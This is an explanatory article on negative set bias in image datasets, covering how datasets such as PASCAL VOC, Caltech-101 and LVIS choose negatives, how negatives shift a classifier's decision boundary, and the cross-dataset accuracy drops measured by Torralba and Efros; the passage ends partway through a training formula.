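# Negative examples in image datasets: whether they represent the rest of the world, and how they skew classifiers

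## Negative examples and what datasets use for them

An image classifier learns to recognise a class of thing, such as cars, from labelled pictures. Positive examples contain a car and negative examples do not. The negative examples that a dataset supplies for a class are called its negative set. Nearly everything in the visual world is not a car, but a negative set holds perhaps a few thousand pictures. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros used the name negative set bias for the error that arises when those pictures do not represent what the classifier will have to reject in use. They listed four kinds of dataset bias and thought this one got the least attention.

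### Scores, thresholds and average precision

The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) challenge, an annual competition that began in 2005 and became a standard benchmark, treated recognition as a yes-or-no question for each class, such as whether an image contains a car. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, by its organisers Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, explains that entrants had to give each image a score instead of a yes or no. A higher score means greater confidence that a car is present. The classifier's user then picks a threshold and treats every image that scores above it as a car image. An image without a car that scores above the threshold is a false positive. Recall is the share of all car images that score above the threshold, and precision is the share of images above the threshold that contain a car.

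The 2007 test set had 4,952 images, 721 of them with a car, so the base rate of cars was about 15%. A program that always answered "no car" would have been right on 85% of the images, and for reasons like this the organisers did not score entrants on plain accuracy. If a classifier, at some threshold, picks out 600 of the 721 car images and 200 of the 4,231 others, its recall is 83% and its precision is 75%. Its true negative rate, the share of negatives that it correctly rejects, is 95%. Suppose the same classifier is then used with a camera for which only one image in a thousand shows a car. If the recall and the true negative rate stay the same, then in 100,000 images it finds 83 of the 100 with cars but also picks out about 4,700 without one, so its precision falls below 2%.

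Average precision (AP) summarizes the whole ranking without fixing a threshold. Everingham and colleagues averaged the precision at eleven levels of recall, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At each level they used the best precision that a method reached at that recall or higher, which smooths out small irregularities. For example, if three of ten images contain cars and a classifier ranks those three first, second and fifth, its AP is about 0.85. Adding one negative, a van that scores higher than every other image, lowers the AP to 0.61, while adding a thousand blank walls that score lower than every other image doesn't change the AP.

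An AP figure therefore depends on which negatives are in the test set, as well as how many. Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019) tested the effect of number alone in *LVIS*, a dataset with more than 1,000 object categories. They held a detector's output fixed and raised the number of negative images per category from 50 to 5,000, and AP fell by only about 2 points. The added images were ordinary photographs from the same collection, and presumably few contained anything the detector ranked above a real object.

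### From whole images to image regions

Image classification means deciding whether an image contains an object such as a car, while detection means finding where the cars are. The classic way to detect them is to slide a window across the image at many positions and sizes and classify each crop as if it were a separate image. Every crop without a car is a negative, so a single street photograph yields a handful of positives and a great many negatives, such as patches of road, sky and shop front. Everingham and colleagues put the ratio at many thousands of negatives for every positive.

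Torralba and Efros tested whole-image classifiers on 50 positives and 1,000 negatives (20 negatives per positive), and detectors on 10 positives and 20,000 negatives (2,000 per positive). The training sets had far fewer negatives per positive because some of the datasets were too small to supply more. Classifiers were trained on 500 positives and 2,000 negatives, and detectors on 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, so detectors had 10 negatives per positive in training and 2,000 in testing.

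### Where the negatives come from

Negative examples are mostly a by-product of collecting something else. For the 2007 VOC dataset, the organisers downloaded 500,000 images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, using keywords for each of twenty classes. The car keywords included "hatchback" and "limousine" but also "traffic", "street" and "suburban". Annotators then considered about 44,000 of these images and threw out, among others, those that showed none of the twenty classes, which would have included a picture of a bare hillside. Every remaining "not car" image therefore contained an aeroplane, a sheep, a sofa, a person or something else from the list.

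Everingham and colleagues acknowledged that the class frequencies in their dataset do not represent those on Flickr, since towards the end annotators were told to discard every image without one of the scarcer classes, such as sheep. The set also had too many Christmas trees, because Flickr listed recent pictures first and they downloaded the images in January. Dropping the search keywords would not have helped much, because random Flickr images were overwhelmingly party scenes full of people.

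Researchers built other datasets one class at a time from search engine results. For Caltech-101, an early collection of 101 object categories, they picked names from a dictionary, searched for each on Google's image search and removed irrelevant results by hand. If "car" is the target class, the negatives from the other classes include accordions and pagodas. Caltech-101 also has a separate background folder, the closest an early dataset came to deliberately representing everything else. *One-Shot Learning of Object Categories* reports that the folder's images came from searching Google for the word "things". An earlier paper, *Learning Generative Visual Models from Few Training Examples*, called them "assorted junk images from the Internet". Its tests used 50 images of an object and 50 from this folder, so half the test images contained the object, a proportion that few cameras would encounter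 in use. The successor dataset, *Caltech 256*, has a larger "clutter" category for the same purpose.

Negatives for a car detector can also be random crops from the training photographs, taken where nobody has marked a car. The supply is large, but every crop comes from photographs already in the dataset, and the method relies on complete labels. In LabelMe, where volunteers choose what to outline, an unmarked region may well contain a car. A crop showing that car would be a mislabelled negative, an example listed as negative that contains the target.

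Gupta and colleagues chose negative images for LVIS more carefully than most. For each category, they drew images at random from those not already listed as positive, asked up to five annotators whether the category appeared, and rejected the image if any of them said yes. They continued until the negative set reached 1% of the dataset. They score a detector on a category using only the images in its positive and negative sets, so nobody has to check all 164,000 images for every category. The images they drew from were not a random sample, because they came from COCO, an earlier dataset. *Microsoft COCO* (2014) reports that its makers searched Flickr for pairs of objects such as "dog + car" to get busier pictures.

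In recent systems that take free text, a negative can be a phrase instead of a picture. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that outlines every instance of whatever a short phrase names, such as "yellow school bus". Its training data include images paired with phrases for things they don't show. A street photograph may be a positive for "car" and a negative for "ambulance". The first round used randomly sampled images and phrases from a simple captioning program. After that, the team had a language model propose negative phrases that the current version of SAM 3 was likely to get wrong.

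None of these methods samples the rest of the world. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that in most domains no method could. They cite a conservative lower bound of 10^400 for the number of distinct 1200 by 1200 pixel photographs a camera could take. Dataset makers instead use quota sampling. They name some classes, decide how many images each should have, and fill the quotas by whatever means are convenient. Statisticians have long known that such samples can mislead about anything the quotas do not control. This problem looks worse for negatives than for positives, because "everything else" usually has no quota.

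Goldman and Tsotsos's claim that dataset bias is unsolvable seems too strong for narrow uses. They themselves allow that all the X-rays one hospital takes in a year can pass for a random sample of that hospital's X-rays, provided that the images change little from year to year. Similarly, a classifier for one fixed camera on one road has a "rest of the world" small enough to sample. Torralba and Efros argued in 2011 that it makes little sense to speak of an unbiased picture of the visual world without naming the observer and the task. Negatives are therefore representative if they match the variety and proportions of the non-target images found in a particular use.

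### The four kinds of dataset bias

Torralba and Efros made their list to explain why classifiers lose so much accuracy in cross-dataset tests, where a classifier is trained on one dataset and tested on another that contains the same class.

- Selection bias comes from the kinds of image that collectors gather. One dataset is full of street scenes, another of landscapes, another of whatever a keyword search returns.
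- Capture bias comes from the habits of photographers. In a Google image search for "mug", almost all the mugs had the handle on the right.
- Category or label bias comes from loose definitions, as when one annotator writes "grass" and another "lawn" for the same thing.
- Negative set bias comes from what the dataset offers as the rest of the world, for instance a "not boat" set with hardly any open water in it.

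Torralba and Efros wrote that an unrepresentative or unbalanced negative set "could produce classifiers that are overconfident and not very discriminative". These two faults need separate evidence. A car classifier is not very discriminative if it fails to rank cars above other things, which average precision (AP) measures. It is overconfident if its predicted probabilities are higher than the share of its predictions that are correct. AP doesn't measure overconfidence because it depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. Torralba and Efros scored their car and person classifiers by AP, including in the tests that swapped only the negatives, so those results are evidence about discrimination, while overconfidence remained a conjecture.

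Negative set bias can arise even when collectors avoid the other three biases. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) attributes it to datasets covering different categories. Two datasets may use the same definition of a car but have different negative examples, because each takes its negatives from its own remaining classes.

### Object-centred and scene-centred datasets

Object-centred datasets consist mainly of pictures of one large object in the middle of the frame, with little else in view. *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition* describes Caltech-101 this way, with little clutter and stereotypical poses. Amazon Berkeley Objects is an extreme case, since most of its images show a single product on a white background, according to *Scene-centric vs. Object-centric Image-Text Cross-modal Retrieval* (2023). Scene-centred datasets hold pictures of places and events with many objects in them,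 some small or half hidden. *Multi-Task Learning for Visual Scene Understanding* (2022) counts COCO and OpenImages as scene-centred, and ImageNet, the large collection on which much of modern image recognition was trained, as object-centred. Torralba and Efros treated Caltech-101 and MSRC, a small set from Microsoft Research, as object-centred, and SUN09 and LabelMe as scene-centred. When they trained a program to tell which of twelve datasets an image came from, it mostly confused datasets with others of the same kind.

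What counts as "not car" depends on whether a dataset is object-centred or scene-centred. In an object-centred dataset, it is a different object, alone in the frame, and a crop taken beside that object may be nearly blank. In a scene-centred dataset, it may be a street with bicycles, a bus shelter and no car, which has much in common with the positive examples. A classifier trained only to distinguish cars from unrelated objects, such as accordions, has not been trained to reject street scenes without cars.

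### Representative, hard and matched negatives

Negatives can be chosen to be representative, hard or matched. Suppose the car classifier is for a phone app that users point at anything they like. Representative negatives would be mostly faces, meals, pets and screens. Hard negatives, which a classifier is prone to mistake for positives, would be vans, toy cars and reflections in shop windows. Matched negatives share the positives' source, format and content except for the property to be recognised, so here they would be the same streets and car parks, photographed with the same phones when no car was there.

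The case for matching is clearest with boats, an example from Torralba and Efros that Goldman and Tsotsos also discuss. Nearly every photograph of a boat also shows water. If the negatives are sofas and sheep, a classifier can do well by detecting water instead of boats. That shortcut fails only if the negatives include plenty of rivers, lakes and sea without boats.

One set can rarely do all of this. A representative set for the phone app contains so many dinner plates and so few vans that a classifier can score well on it without learning to tell a van from a car. A set full of vans gives the classifier that practice, but it has a far higher share of confusing images than the app will receive, so precision measured on it will be too low. Images of empty streets help the classifier separate the car from the road, but they are no use for testing how it handles a plate of spaghetti.

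Hard negatives pose another problem, because which images are hard depends on the classifier. Torralba and Efros pass on a suggestion from Mark Everingham, one of the VOC organisers, to run a few standard algorithms over a very large unlabelled collection, keep the images they accept, and have people remove any that contain the object. They add that a dataset made this way is biased against the algorithms used to make it. A new method could then beat those algorithms on the dataset partly because nobody had searched for images that the new method gets wrong.

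## How the negatives set the decision boundary

Torralba and Efros observed that a dataset defines an object "by what it is not" as well as by what it is. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, this follows from Bayes' rule.

### The ideal classifier

Let x be an image, or whatever features a classifier extracts from it. Write p₊(x) for the frequency of such images among the training positives, p₋(x) for their frequency among the training negatives, and π for the share of positives in the training set. Out of N training images, about N × π × p₊(x) are positives that look like x, and about N × (1 − π) × p₋(x) are negatives that look like x. The probability that an image like x is positive is the first number divided by the sum of the two:

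P(positive | x) = π p₊(x) / (π p₊(x) + (1 − π) p₋(x))

The usual training methods penalise a classifier for giving the correct label a low probability. With enough data and a flexible enough classifier, the average penalty is smallest when the outputs match this formula, so the formula describes the ideal classifier for that training set.

Changing only the negative set changes p₋(x), and with it the right answer for the same image. It also moves the decision boundary, which separates the images the classifier accepts from those it rejects. With a threshold of 0.5 and equal numbers of positives and negatives, the boundary lies where p₊(x) = p₋(x).

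The formula is easier to use as odds, meaning the probability of "positive" divided by the probability of "negative":

odds = π / (1 − π) × p₊(x) / p₋(x)

The share π multiplies the odds of every image by the same amount, so the odds differ between images only because of p₊(x) / p₋(x). The classifier therefore gives weight to features that are common among the positives and rare among the negatives, whether or not they are part of the object. A balloon would count as evidence of happiness in a dataset without sad balloon pictures, and even a file format can count as evidence.

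*Class Unbiasing for Generalization in Medical Diagnosis* (Zuo, Mak and colleagues, 2025) uses diabetes as an example. Diabetic patients often have a high body mass index (BMI), but so do many people without diabetes, and a classifier that relies on BMI will wrongly flag many of them. If 80% of patients and 80% of healthy controls had a high BMI, it would be useless for diagnosis. Zuo and colleagues define the problem as a feature being informative about some classes but not others. That can't strictly happen with only two classes, because whatever raises the probability of one lowers the probability of the other by the same amount. The example still shows why a feature's frequency among the positives isn't enough to judge its usefulness.

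### Boats and water

Torralba and Efros gave no numbers for their example of a classifier that detects water instead of boats, so these are invented. Suppose a hull is visible in 80% of boat images and water in 95%, and something that looks like a hull, such as a bathtub, appears in 5% of negatives. There are as many positives as negatives, and within each group hulls and water occur independently.

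An empty lake has water and no hull. Among boat images, that combination has a frequency of 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19 (the hull might be hidden behind a jetty). Its frequency among the negatives depends on how many of them show water:

- If 2% do, it is 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019, and the lake's score for "boat" is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.019) = 0.91.
- If 40% do, it is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, and the score is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.38) = 0.33.

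The same steps give the scores for the other combinations.

| Image | Water in 2% of negatives | Water in 40% of negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Hull and water (a boat at sea) | 0.999 | 0.97 |
| Hull, no water (a boat on a trailer) | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Water, no hull (an empty lake) | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Neither (a sofa) | 0.01 | 0.02 |

When few negatives show water, the classifier ranks the empty lake above the boat on a trailer, so both its ranking and its probabilities are worse. The order reverses once water appears in more than 20% of negatives. Both columns use the same boat images.

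A score of 0.91 is correct for the training set, where ten out of every eleven images with water and no visible hull contain a boat. It is too high when the classifier is used on images where empty lakes are more common.

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, proved a related result for programs that learn from whole-image labels and then have to mark the object's pixels. They treat an image as a set of patches, each showing one cue, such as a duck's feet or water. Even if the program knows exactly how likely each cue is to come from a duck image, no threshold can separate the duck from its background when some background cue has a higher probability than some part of the duck. For feet and water, the ratio that matters is

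p(duck | feet) / p(duck | water) = [p(feet | duck) / p(water | duck)] × [p(water) / p(feet)]

and the method fails if it is below 1. Duck photographs on Flickr show far more water than feet, which makes the first bracket small. Choe and colleagues suggest collecting more pictures with visible feet, or adding pictures of water without ducks, which raises p(water). The failure does require that some duckless images contain patches resembling duck feet. Otherwise feet would be perfect evidence and no background could beat them.

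The boat example shows the same effect. A hull alone gives a probability of 0.94 for "boat". Water alone gives 0.98 when 2% of negatives show water, and 0.70 when 40% do.

### Representative and sufficient negatives

Torralba and Efros asked whether a negative set is sufficient as well as representative. A sufficient set has enough confusing cases for the classifier to learn, for example, to tell a boat from its usual surroundings.

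A representative set can fall short of this, just as the phone app's representative set had too few vans. If 2% of the non-boat images in use show water, a representative set of 2,000 negatives has about 40 water images, and a classifier that accepts all 40 as boats can still reject the other 98% of the negatives.

Torralba and Efros tested whether negative sets were representative by pooling the negatives of six datasets. They did not test whether the sets were sufficient, because a general test would need a huge amount of labelled, unbiased negative data. Even for boats alone, someone would have to check that none of the many pictures of water contained a boat. They expected insufficient negatives to matter most in whole-image classification, which has far fewer negatives per positive than detection. Later researchers made the question manageable by studying particular pairings, such as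 trains and rails.

### Objects that usually appear together

In *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2020), Singh, Mahajan and colleagues studied COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO with 171 labelled categories. It has 2,209 images of skis with a person and only 29 of skis without one, so the absence of a person is strong evidence against skis. If half the negatives (images without skis) had no person, that absence would divide the odds of skis by nearly 40.

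For each category, Singh and colleagues looked for the companion whose absence most reduced the classifier's predicted probability, and they kept the 20 most dependent pairs. They then ran one test in which every positive included the companion and another in which none did. A standard classifier's mean AP was 66.2 with the companion and 24.5 without it. This gap probably overstates the effect, since the two tests have different numbers of positives and AP tends to fall when positives are scarcer. Comparing classifiers on the same test avoids this problem. Giving ten times the weight to training images without the companion raised mean AP from 24.5 to 30.4 on the test without it, but lowered mean AP from 66.2 to 60.8 on the test with it.

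Newer systems have the same weakness. *SpurLens* (2025) reports that multimodal language models, which take both images and text, recognised objects less accurately when the usual cues were absent. The size of the drop varied a lot between classes.

### Deleting the object and keeping the background

The opposite test keeps the context and removes the object. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, did this with inpainting, in which a program erases an object and fills the hole with plausible background. From a picture of a keyboard and monitors, they made one copy without the keyboard and another without the monitors. Their classifier's score for "keyboard" was higher on the copy without a keyboard (4.67) than on the copy that still had one (1.99).

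They repeated the comparison for the 80 object classes of COCO. In 34% of cases, the classifier gave the copy with the object removed a higher score than at least one copy that kept the object but had another object removed. For computer mice the figure was over 90%, even though the classifier's AP for mice was 0.88. Ordinary test images presumably contain the same pairings as the training images, so AP didn't expose the problem. Inpainting traces are unlikely to explain the result, since the same program edited both copies.

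Water seems to affect real classifiers as it does in the example with invented numbers. *Corner Cases* (2025) tested ImageNet models on pictures with the object inpainted away, and the models still predicted some of the classes, including gondola and canoe. For *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues collected unedited photographs that show the feature associated with a class without the object itself, and found that the feature alone was enough to trigger the prediction.

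Classifiers can learn a lot from backgrounds. *Noise or Signal* (2020) describes models that learned nine groups of ImageNet classes from backgrounds alone. They classified about 40–50% of normal images correctly, against 11% by chance. How much a classifier relies on backgrounds depends on how consistently they are paired with classes in training. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) tested whether classifiers that sort waterbirds from landbirds could reject pictures of neither. Pictures with a familiar background, such as a boat on water, were harder to reject than pictures with an unfamiliar one, and rejection got worse as the training correlation between bird and background rose.

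### Adding the background without the object

If a shortcut arises because the negatives lack water, one remedy is to add images of water to them. *The effect of scene context on weakly supervised semantic segmentation* (Kamalzare, Kahani and colleagues, 2019) tested this approach for boats and trains, using models that learn from whole-image labels to mark each object's pixels. These models often marked the sea as "boat". Earlier researchers had added web images for every class, but this hardly helped with boats or trains, presumably because the new boat pictures also showed water.

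Kamalzare and colleagues used a scene classifier to find the settings specific to each object. They then added 10,000 pictures of those settings, after removing any that contained a boat or a train. Intersection over union (IoU) rose by up to 26 points for boats and 20 for trains. IoU is the overlap between the marked and true pixels divided by the total area they cover.

*Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation using Out-of-Distribution Data* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing whether the negatives are sufficient. The team ran a classifier over images labelled as containing none of the 20 VOC classes, kept those that scored at least 0.5 for some class, and had people remove any that did contain the object. This left 5,190 images, such as rails without a train. Adding them to the training set raised the mean IoU of the first rough object maps from 49.5 to 53.3, and adding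 just one image per class raised it by 2 points. Trains, aeroplanes, boats, birds and horses, which all have a typical background, gained most. Training on 100 of these images and 2,000 ordinary ones worked as well as training on the original 10,582 ordinary images alone.

Labelling the new images as negatives, though, only raised mean IoU from 49.5 to 50.0 on its own. Most of the gain required an extra term in the training objective, which pushes the classifier's internal features for the object-free scenes away from its features for the objects. So whether a negative set is sufficient seems to depend on the training method as well as the images. Both studies measured how well the models marked pixels, which isn't quite the same as whether a classifier accepts an empty lake as a positive.

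Inpainting can produce object-free scenes that nobody has photographed, and these are nearly perfect matched negatives. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021) describes an early version, which removes the foreground of a training image and labels the rest "not y", where y was the original class. That label is hard to use with a classifier that must choose one of several classes, because it cannot answer "none of them". One option tried was to train the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all the classes.

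Shetty and colleagues also trained on their edited images. With the ordinary training objective, the share of cases in which an image without the object scored higher than one with it fell only from 34% to 32%. Adding a penalty for each such case cut the share to 25% overall, and from 95% to 36% for mice. Mean AP on unedited images stayed at 0.60.

The most direct recent work is *CFCamo* (Li, Yoshie and Ieiri, 2026), on finding camouflaged animals and other hidden objects. Every image in the standard datasets for this task contains a camouflaged object. With no negatives, π in the formula is 1 and the ideal output is "yes" for every image. Li and colleagues inpainted the object out of test images and ran an earlier model, Seg-R1, on the edited images. Seg-R1 still drew a box in 38% of those from one test set, although the prompt allowed it to answer that nothing was there.

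They then paired all 4,040 training images with object-removed copies and trained a vision-language model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a numerical reward. For each pair, part of the reward is 4 if the model finds the object in the original and reports nothing in the copy, and 0 if it always draws a box or never draws one. The trained model got both images of a pair right in 80.0–90.8% of cases, depending on the test set. Without the coupling between the two images, the figure was 1.4–5.2%, though the model still did well on the standard tests. Those tests contain only positives, so they can't reveal a model that always finds something.

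Li and colleagues argue that object-removed copies make better negatives than random images, because only the missing object distinguishes them from the positives. *HII-DPO* (2026) argues similarly that, for models that describe images in words, random crops often lose the scene that leads a model to mention an absent object, so they do little to train the model out of the error. *PRISM* (2025) reports a similar error in medicine. A classifier kept detecting support devices in medical images after an editing program had removed them, probably because the devices often accompany fluid around the lungs. Retraining with edited images corrected this in the examples shown.

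Edited negatives introduce their own shortcuts. Li and colleagues used the same inpainting program, ObjectClear, for their training and test pairs, so a model that had learned to spot its traces would also score well. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) describes a check for this problem, in which every edited image was regenerated with a different kind of program and the results showed the same broad pattern. Objects can also leave evidence outside the erased area, a problem that *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) raises for driving scenes. A removed boat may leave a wake or a reflection, in which case the label "not boat" would mislead the classifier.

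Another approach changes the positives. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a method that cuts out objects and pastes them onto randomly chosen backgrounds. If the same fraction of pasted boat images and negatives showed water, the classifier would give water no weight, and the empty lake in the example above would score 0.17 whatever that fraction was.

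### When context is good evidence

Removing all influence of the background is often a bad idea. By the formula, the classifier should give weight to water if water is more common with boats than without them in the images it will be used on. For a phone app whose users rarely photograph empty water, 0.91 may be about right for a picture with water and no visible hull. A coastguard drone spends most of its time over empty sea, so water gives it almost no evidence about whether a boat is present.

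Context helps most when the object is small, blurred or partly hidden. *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* (2018) describes a network that predicts which object belongs in a blanked-out box using only the surroundings. The network also needs negatives, which are boxes where no object belongs.

Singh and colleagues found that discarding every training image that showed an object with its usual companion cut mean AP from 66.2 to 28.7 on tests where the companion was present. This also removed nearly all the pictures of skis, which makes the drop weaker evidence for the value of context. Their two remedies can be compared more fairly because both kept the images. One discouraged the classifier from using the same regions for an object and its companion, and scored 64.9 with the companion and 26.4 without. The other let the classifier use context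 when the companion was present and suppressed it otherwise. It scored 66.0 and 28.8, so using context selectively worked better in both tests.

*The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports a similar result for methods that direct a model's attention to a marked region. These methods did poorly on data unlike the training data when only the object was marked. They did better than ordinary training when the region also included the relevant parts of the background and there was enough training data.

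Judging whether a particular dependence is harmful requires considering the task. Shetty and colleagues found that erasing a plant changed how a model labelled its pot in 50% of cases, often to "trash can". They considered this reasonable because an empty pot looks like one. The same model used parked and passing cars to tell road from sidewalk, and its IoU for sidewalks was 0.67 in images with cars but 0.40 in images without. That dependence is unacceptable in a self-driving car, which must also recognise empty roads. Training on images with objects removed raised the sidewalk IoU in car-free images to 0.46.

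## The drop in accuracy between datasets

A classifier that relies on water to find boats can still score well on test images from its own dataset. Torralba and Efros therefore tested classifiers on images from other datasets and measured how much their average precision (AP) dropped.

### The 2011 test

The experiment used six datasets with labelled cars and people: SUN09, LabelMe, PASCAL VOC 2007, ImageNet, Caltech-101 and MSRC. For each dataset, a classifier and a detector were trained for cars and another pair for people, 24 models in all, using standard methods of the time. The detectors described each window of an image by the directions of the edges in it and scored it with a linear support vector machine (SVM), which adds up weighted features. The whole-image classifiers counted how often certain small patterns occurred in an image, ignoring their positions, and passed the counts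 to a nonlinear SVM. Every model was then tested on all six datasets, and the results were averaged over 20 runs.

This table gives the AP for car classification. Each row is a training set and each column is a test set.

| Trained on | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | MSRC | Mean of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 29.5 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 16.9 | 21.9 | 19.8 |
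| LabelMe | 14.7 | 34.0 | 16.7 | 22.9 | 43.6 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| PASCAL | 10.1 | 25.5 | 35.2 | 43.9 | 44.2 | 39.4 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet | 11.4 | 29.6 | 36.0 | 57.4 | 52.3 | 42.7 | 34.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 7.5 | 31.1 | 19.5 | 33.1 | 96.9 | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| MSRC | 9.3 | 27.0 | 24.9 | 32.6 | 40.3 | 68.4 | 26.8 |

On average, the car classifiers scored 53.4 on their own dataset and 27.5 on the others, a drop of 48%. Torralba and Efros say a drop this large would move the winner of the PASCAL competition to near the bottom. The classifier trained on Caltech-101 was almost perfect on its own dataset but scored 7.5 on SUN09, where ranking the images at random would score about 5.

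The other three tasks also showed large average losses. Mean AP fell from 72.4 to 44.8 for car detection, from 43.7 to 23.4 for person classification and from 71.1 to 45.6 for person detection. The next table gives the percent drop for each training set, which is the home score minus the mean score elsewhere, divided by the home score. A negative number means the score was higher elsewhere.

| Trained on | Car classification | Car detection | Person classification | Person detection |
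|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 30% | 26% | 20% | 24% |
| LabelMe | 28% | 23% | 57% | 20% |
| PASCAL | 7% | 4% | −31% | −6% |
| ImageNet | 40% | 18% | −63% | 15% |
| Caltech-101 | 73% | 78% | 75% | 77% |
| MSRC | 61% | 55% | 62% | 54% |

### Why some scores rose

The person classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet and averaged 33.9 on the other five datasets. Two easy tests raised that average: the classifier scored 76.7 on Caltech-101 and 61.0 on MSRC. On SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL it averaged 10.6, about half its score on ImageNet. The person classifier trained on PASCAL shows the same pattern, with scores of about 50 on each of the two easy tests and an average of 12 on SUN09, LabelMe and ImageNet.

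Percent drop compares scores on different tests, so it depends on both how well a classifier transfers and how hard its own dataset's test is. Comparing scores within one column avoids this, because every classifier in a column is tested on the same images. In 20 of the 24 columns across the four tasks, the classifier or detector trained on the matching dataset did best. In the other four, the best one trained on another dataset beat it by less than two points. PASCAL looks less exceptional by this comparison. Its car classifier scored only 7% lower on other datasets, but classifiers trained on other datasets scored on average 36% lower on PASCAL's cars than PASCAL's own classifier did.

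A classifier's score on its own dataset can also be low because of labelling errors. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* repeated the car test with a different selection of datasets and features from a neural network. The classifier trained on PASCAL scored 14.5 on PASCAL and about 23 on the other datasets. The paper's explanation is that images of busy scenes filed under another class, such as people, may also contain a car. These images are wrongly labelled as negatives, so a good car classifier will lose AP for ranking them highly.

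### Percent drop and the cross-dataset measure

*A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* also objects to percent drop because it discards the score from which the drop started. A classifier that falls from 100 to 25 and one that falls from 25 to 6 have both dropped by about 75%, though the second was never much good. The alternative proposed is a cross-dataset measure, CD, based on the plain difference between the home score (Self) and the mean score on the other datasets (Mean Others):

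CD = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Self − Mean Others) / 100))

A CD of 0.5 means no difference, and higher values mean more bias. The fall from 100 to 25 gives a CD of 0.68, and the fall from 25 to 6 gives 0.55. For the 2011 car classifiers, CD would be 0.67 for Caltech-101, 0.51 for PASCAL and 0.56 for the overall averages. Although the formula's full range is 0 to 1, CD always lies between 0.27 and 0.73 because two AP scores can differ by at most 100 points. It ranks classifiers in the same order as the plain difference in AP would.

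Percent drop and CD can give different answers about which dataset is more biased. A cow classifier trained on ETH80, a set of toy objects photographed against a blue background, scored about 30 on ETH80 and 2 on other datasets. One trained on MSRCORID, a collection from Microsoft Research, scored about 53 on its own dataset and 9 on others. ETH80 is more biased by percent drop (93% against 82%), but MSRCORID is more biased by CD (0.61 against 0.57).

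Percent drop and CD can also give opposite answers about whether a new method is an improvement. In a test with 40 classes, a classifier trained on Caltech-256 with hand-designed features got 25% of images right on Caltech-256 and 12% on other datasets. With neural-network features, it got 73% and 38%. The percent drop shrank from 51.5% to 47.9%, but CD rose from 0.53 to 0.58, which would mean that the bias had become worse. That seems odd, since accuracy on other datasets tripled. Neither measure corrects for the difficulty of the tests, so it is safer to report the accuracy scores and compare classifiers on the same test set.

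### What a training image is worth elsewhere

Torralba and Efros also expressed the loss as a number of training images. Write APᵢʲ(n) for the AP on dataset j of a car detector trained on n examples from dataset i. The value α of one example from dataset i on dataset j is the number that satisfies

APⱼʲ(n) = APᵢʲ(n / α)

One LabelMe car was worth 0.26 PASCAL cars on the PASCAL test, so it would take about 385 LabelMe cars to match 100 from PASCAL. Torralba and Efros imagine someone who has 1,250 PASCAL cars and wants to raise AP by perhaps 10 points. AP grows slowly with the amount of data, so this would take about ten times as many examples, either 12,500 PASCAL cars or nearly 50,000 LabelMe cars.

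A single value of α makes sense only if the two learning curves have the same shape. Torralba and Efros found that log(1 − AP) fell linearly with log(n), so 1 − AP = c × n^(−b) for constants b and c. If b is the same for both training sets, α equals (cⱼ / cᵢ)^(1/b) for any n. If b differs, α changes with the size of the training set and shouldn't be extrapolated far.

The exchange rate between two datasets' images depended on which dataset was used for testing. For training a classifier tested on ImageNet, one PASCAL car image was worth 0.88 ImageNet car images, but for one tested on PASCAL, an ImageNet car image was worth only 0.40 PASCAL car images. Car images from the other datasets were worth nothing when the test set was Caltech-101. Every rate between two different datasets was below 1. Torralba and Efros point out that no theory requires this. A varied dataset could in principle be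 better training material than a narrow dataset's own images. Torralba and Efros judged the value of existing datasets for real-world use to be "better than nothing, but not by much".

These figures probably reflect the negatives as well as the cars. If each detector's negatives came from the same dataset as its cars, as in the main test, then the 0.26 partly reflects LabelMe's negatives.

### A shared model with a bias for each dataset

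If every dataset is a distorted sample of the same visual world, a training method might be able to separate the distortion from the rest. In 2012, Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, tried this with linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an image x by a weight and add up the results. They gave dataset i the weights

wᵢ = w_vw + Δᵢ

where w_vw holds the "visual world" weights, which all the datasets share, and Δᵢ is a bias vector for dataset i alone. Let yᵢⱼ be +1 if example j of dataset i is a positive and −1 if it is a negative. Training minimises

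½‖w_vw‖² + (λ/2) Σᵢ ‖Δᵢ‖² + C₁ Σᵢⱼ ξᵢⱼ + C₂ Σᵢⱼ ρᵢⱼ

under the conditions, for every example, that

yᵢⱼ (w_vw · xᵢⱼ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ

yᵢⱼ ((w_vw + Δᵢ) · xᵢⱼ) ≥ 1 − ρᵢⱼ

ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and ρᵢⱼ ≥ 0

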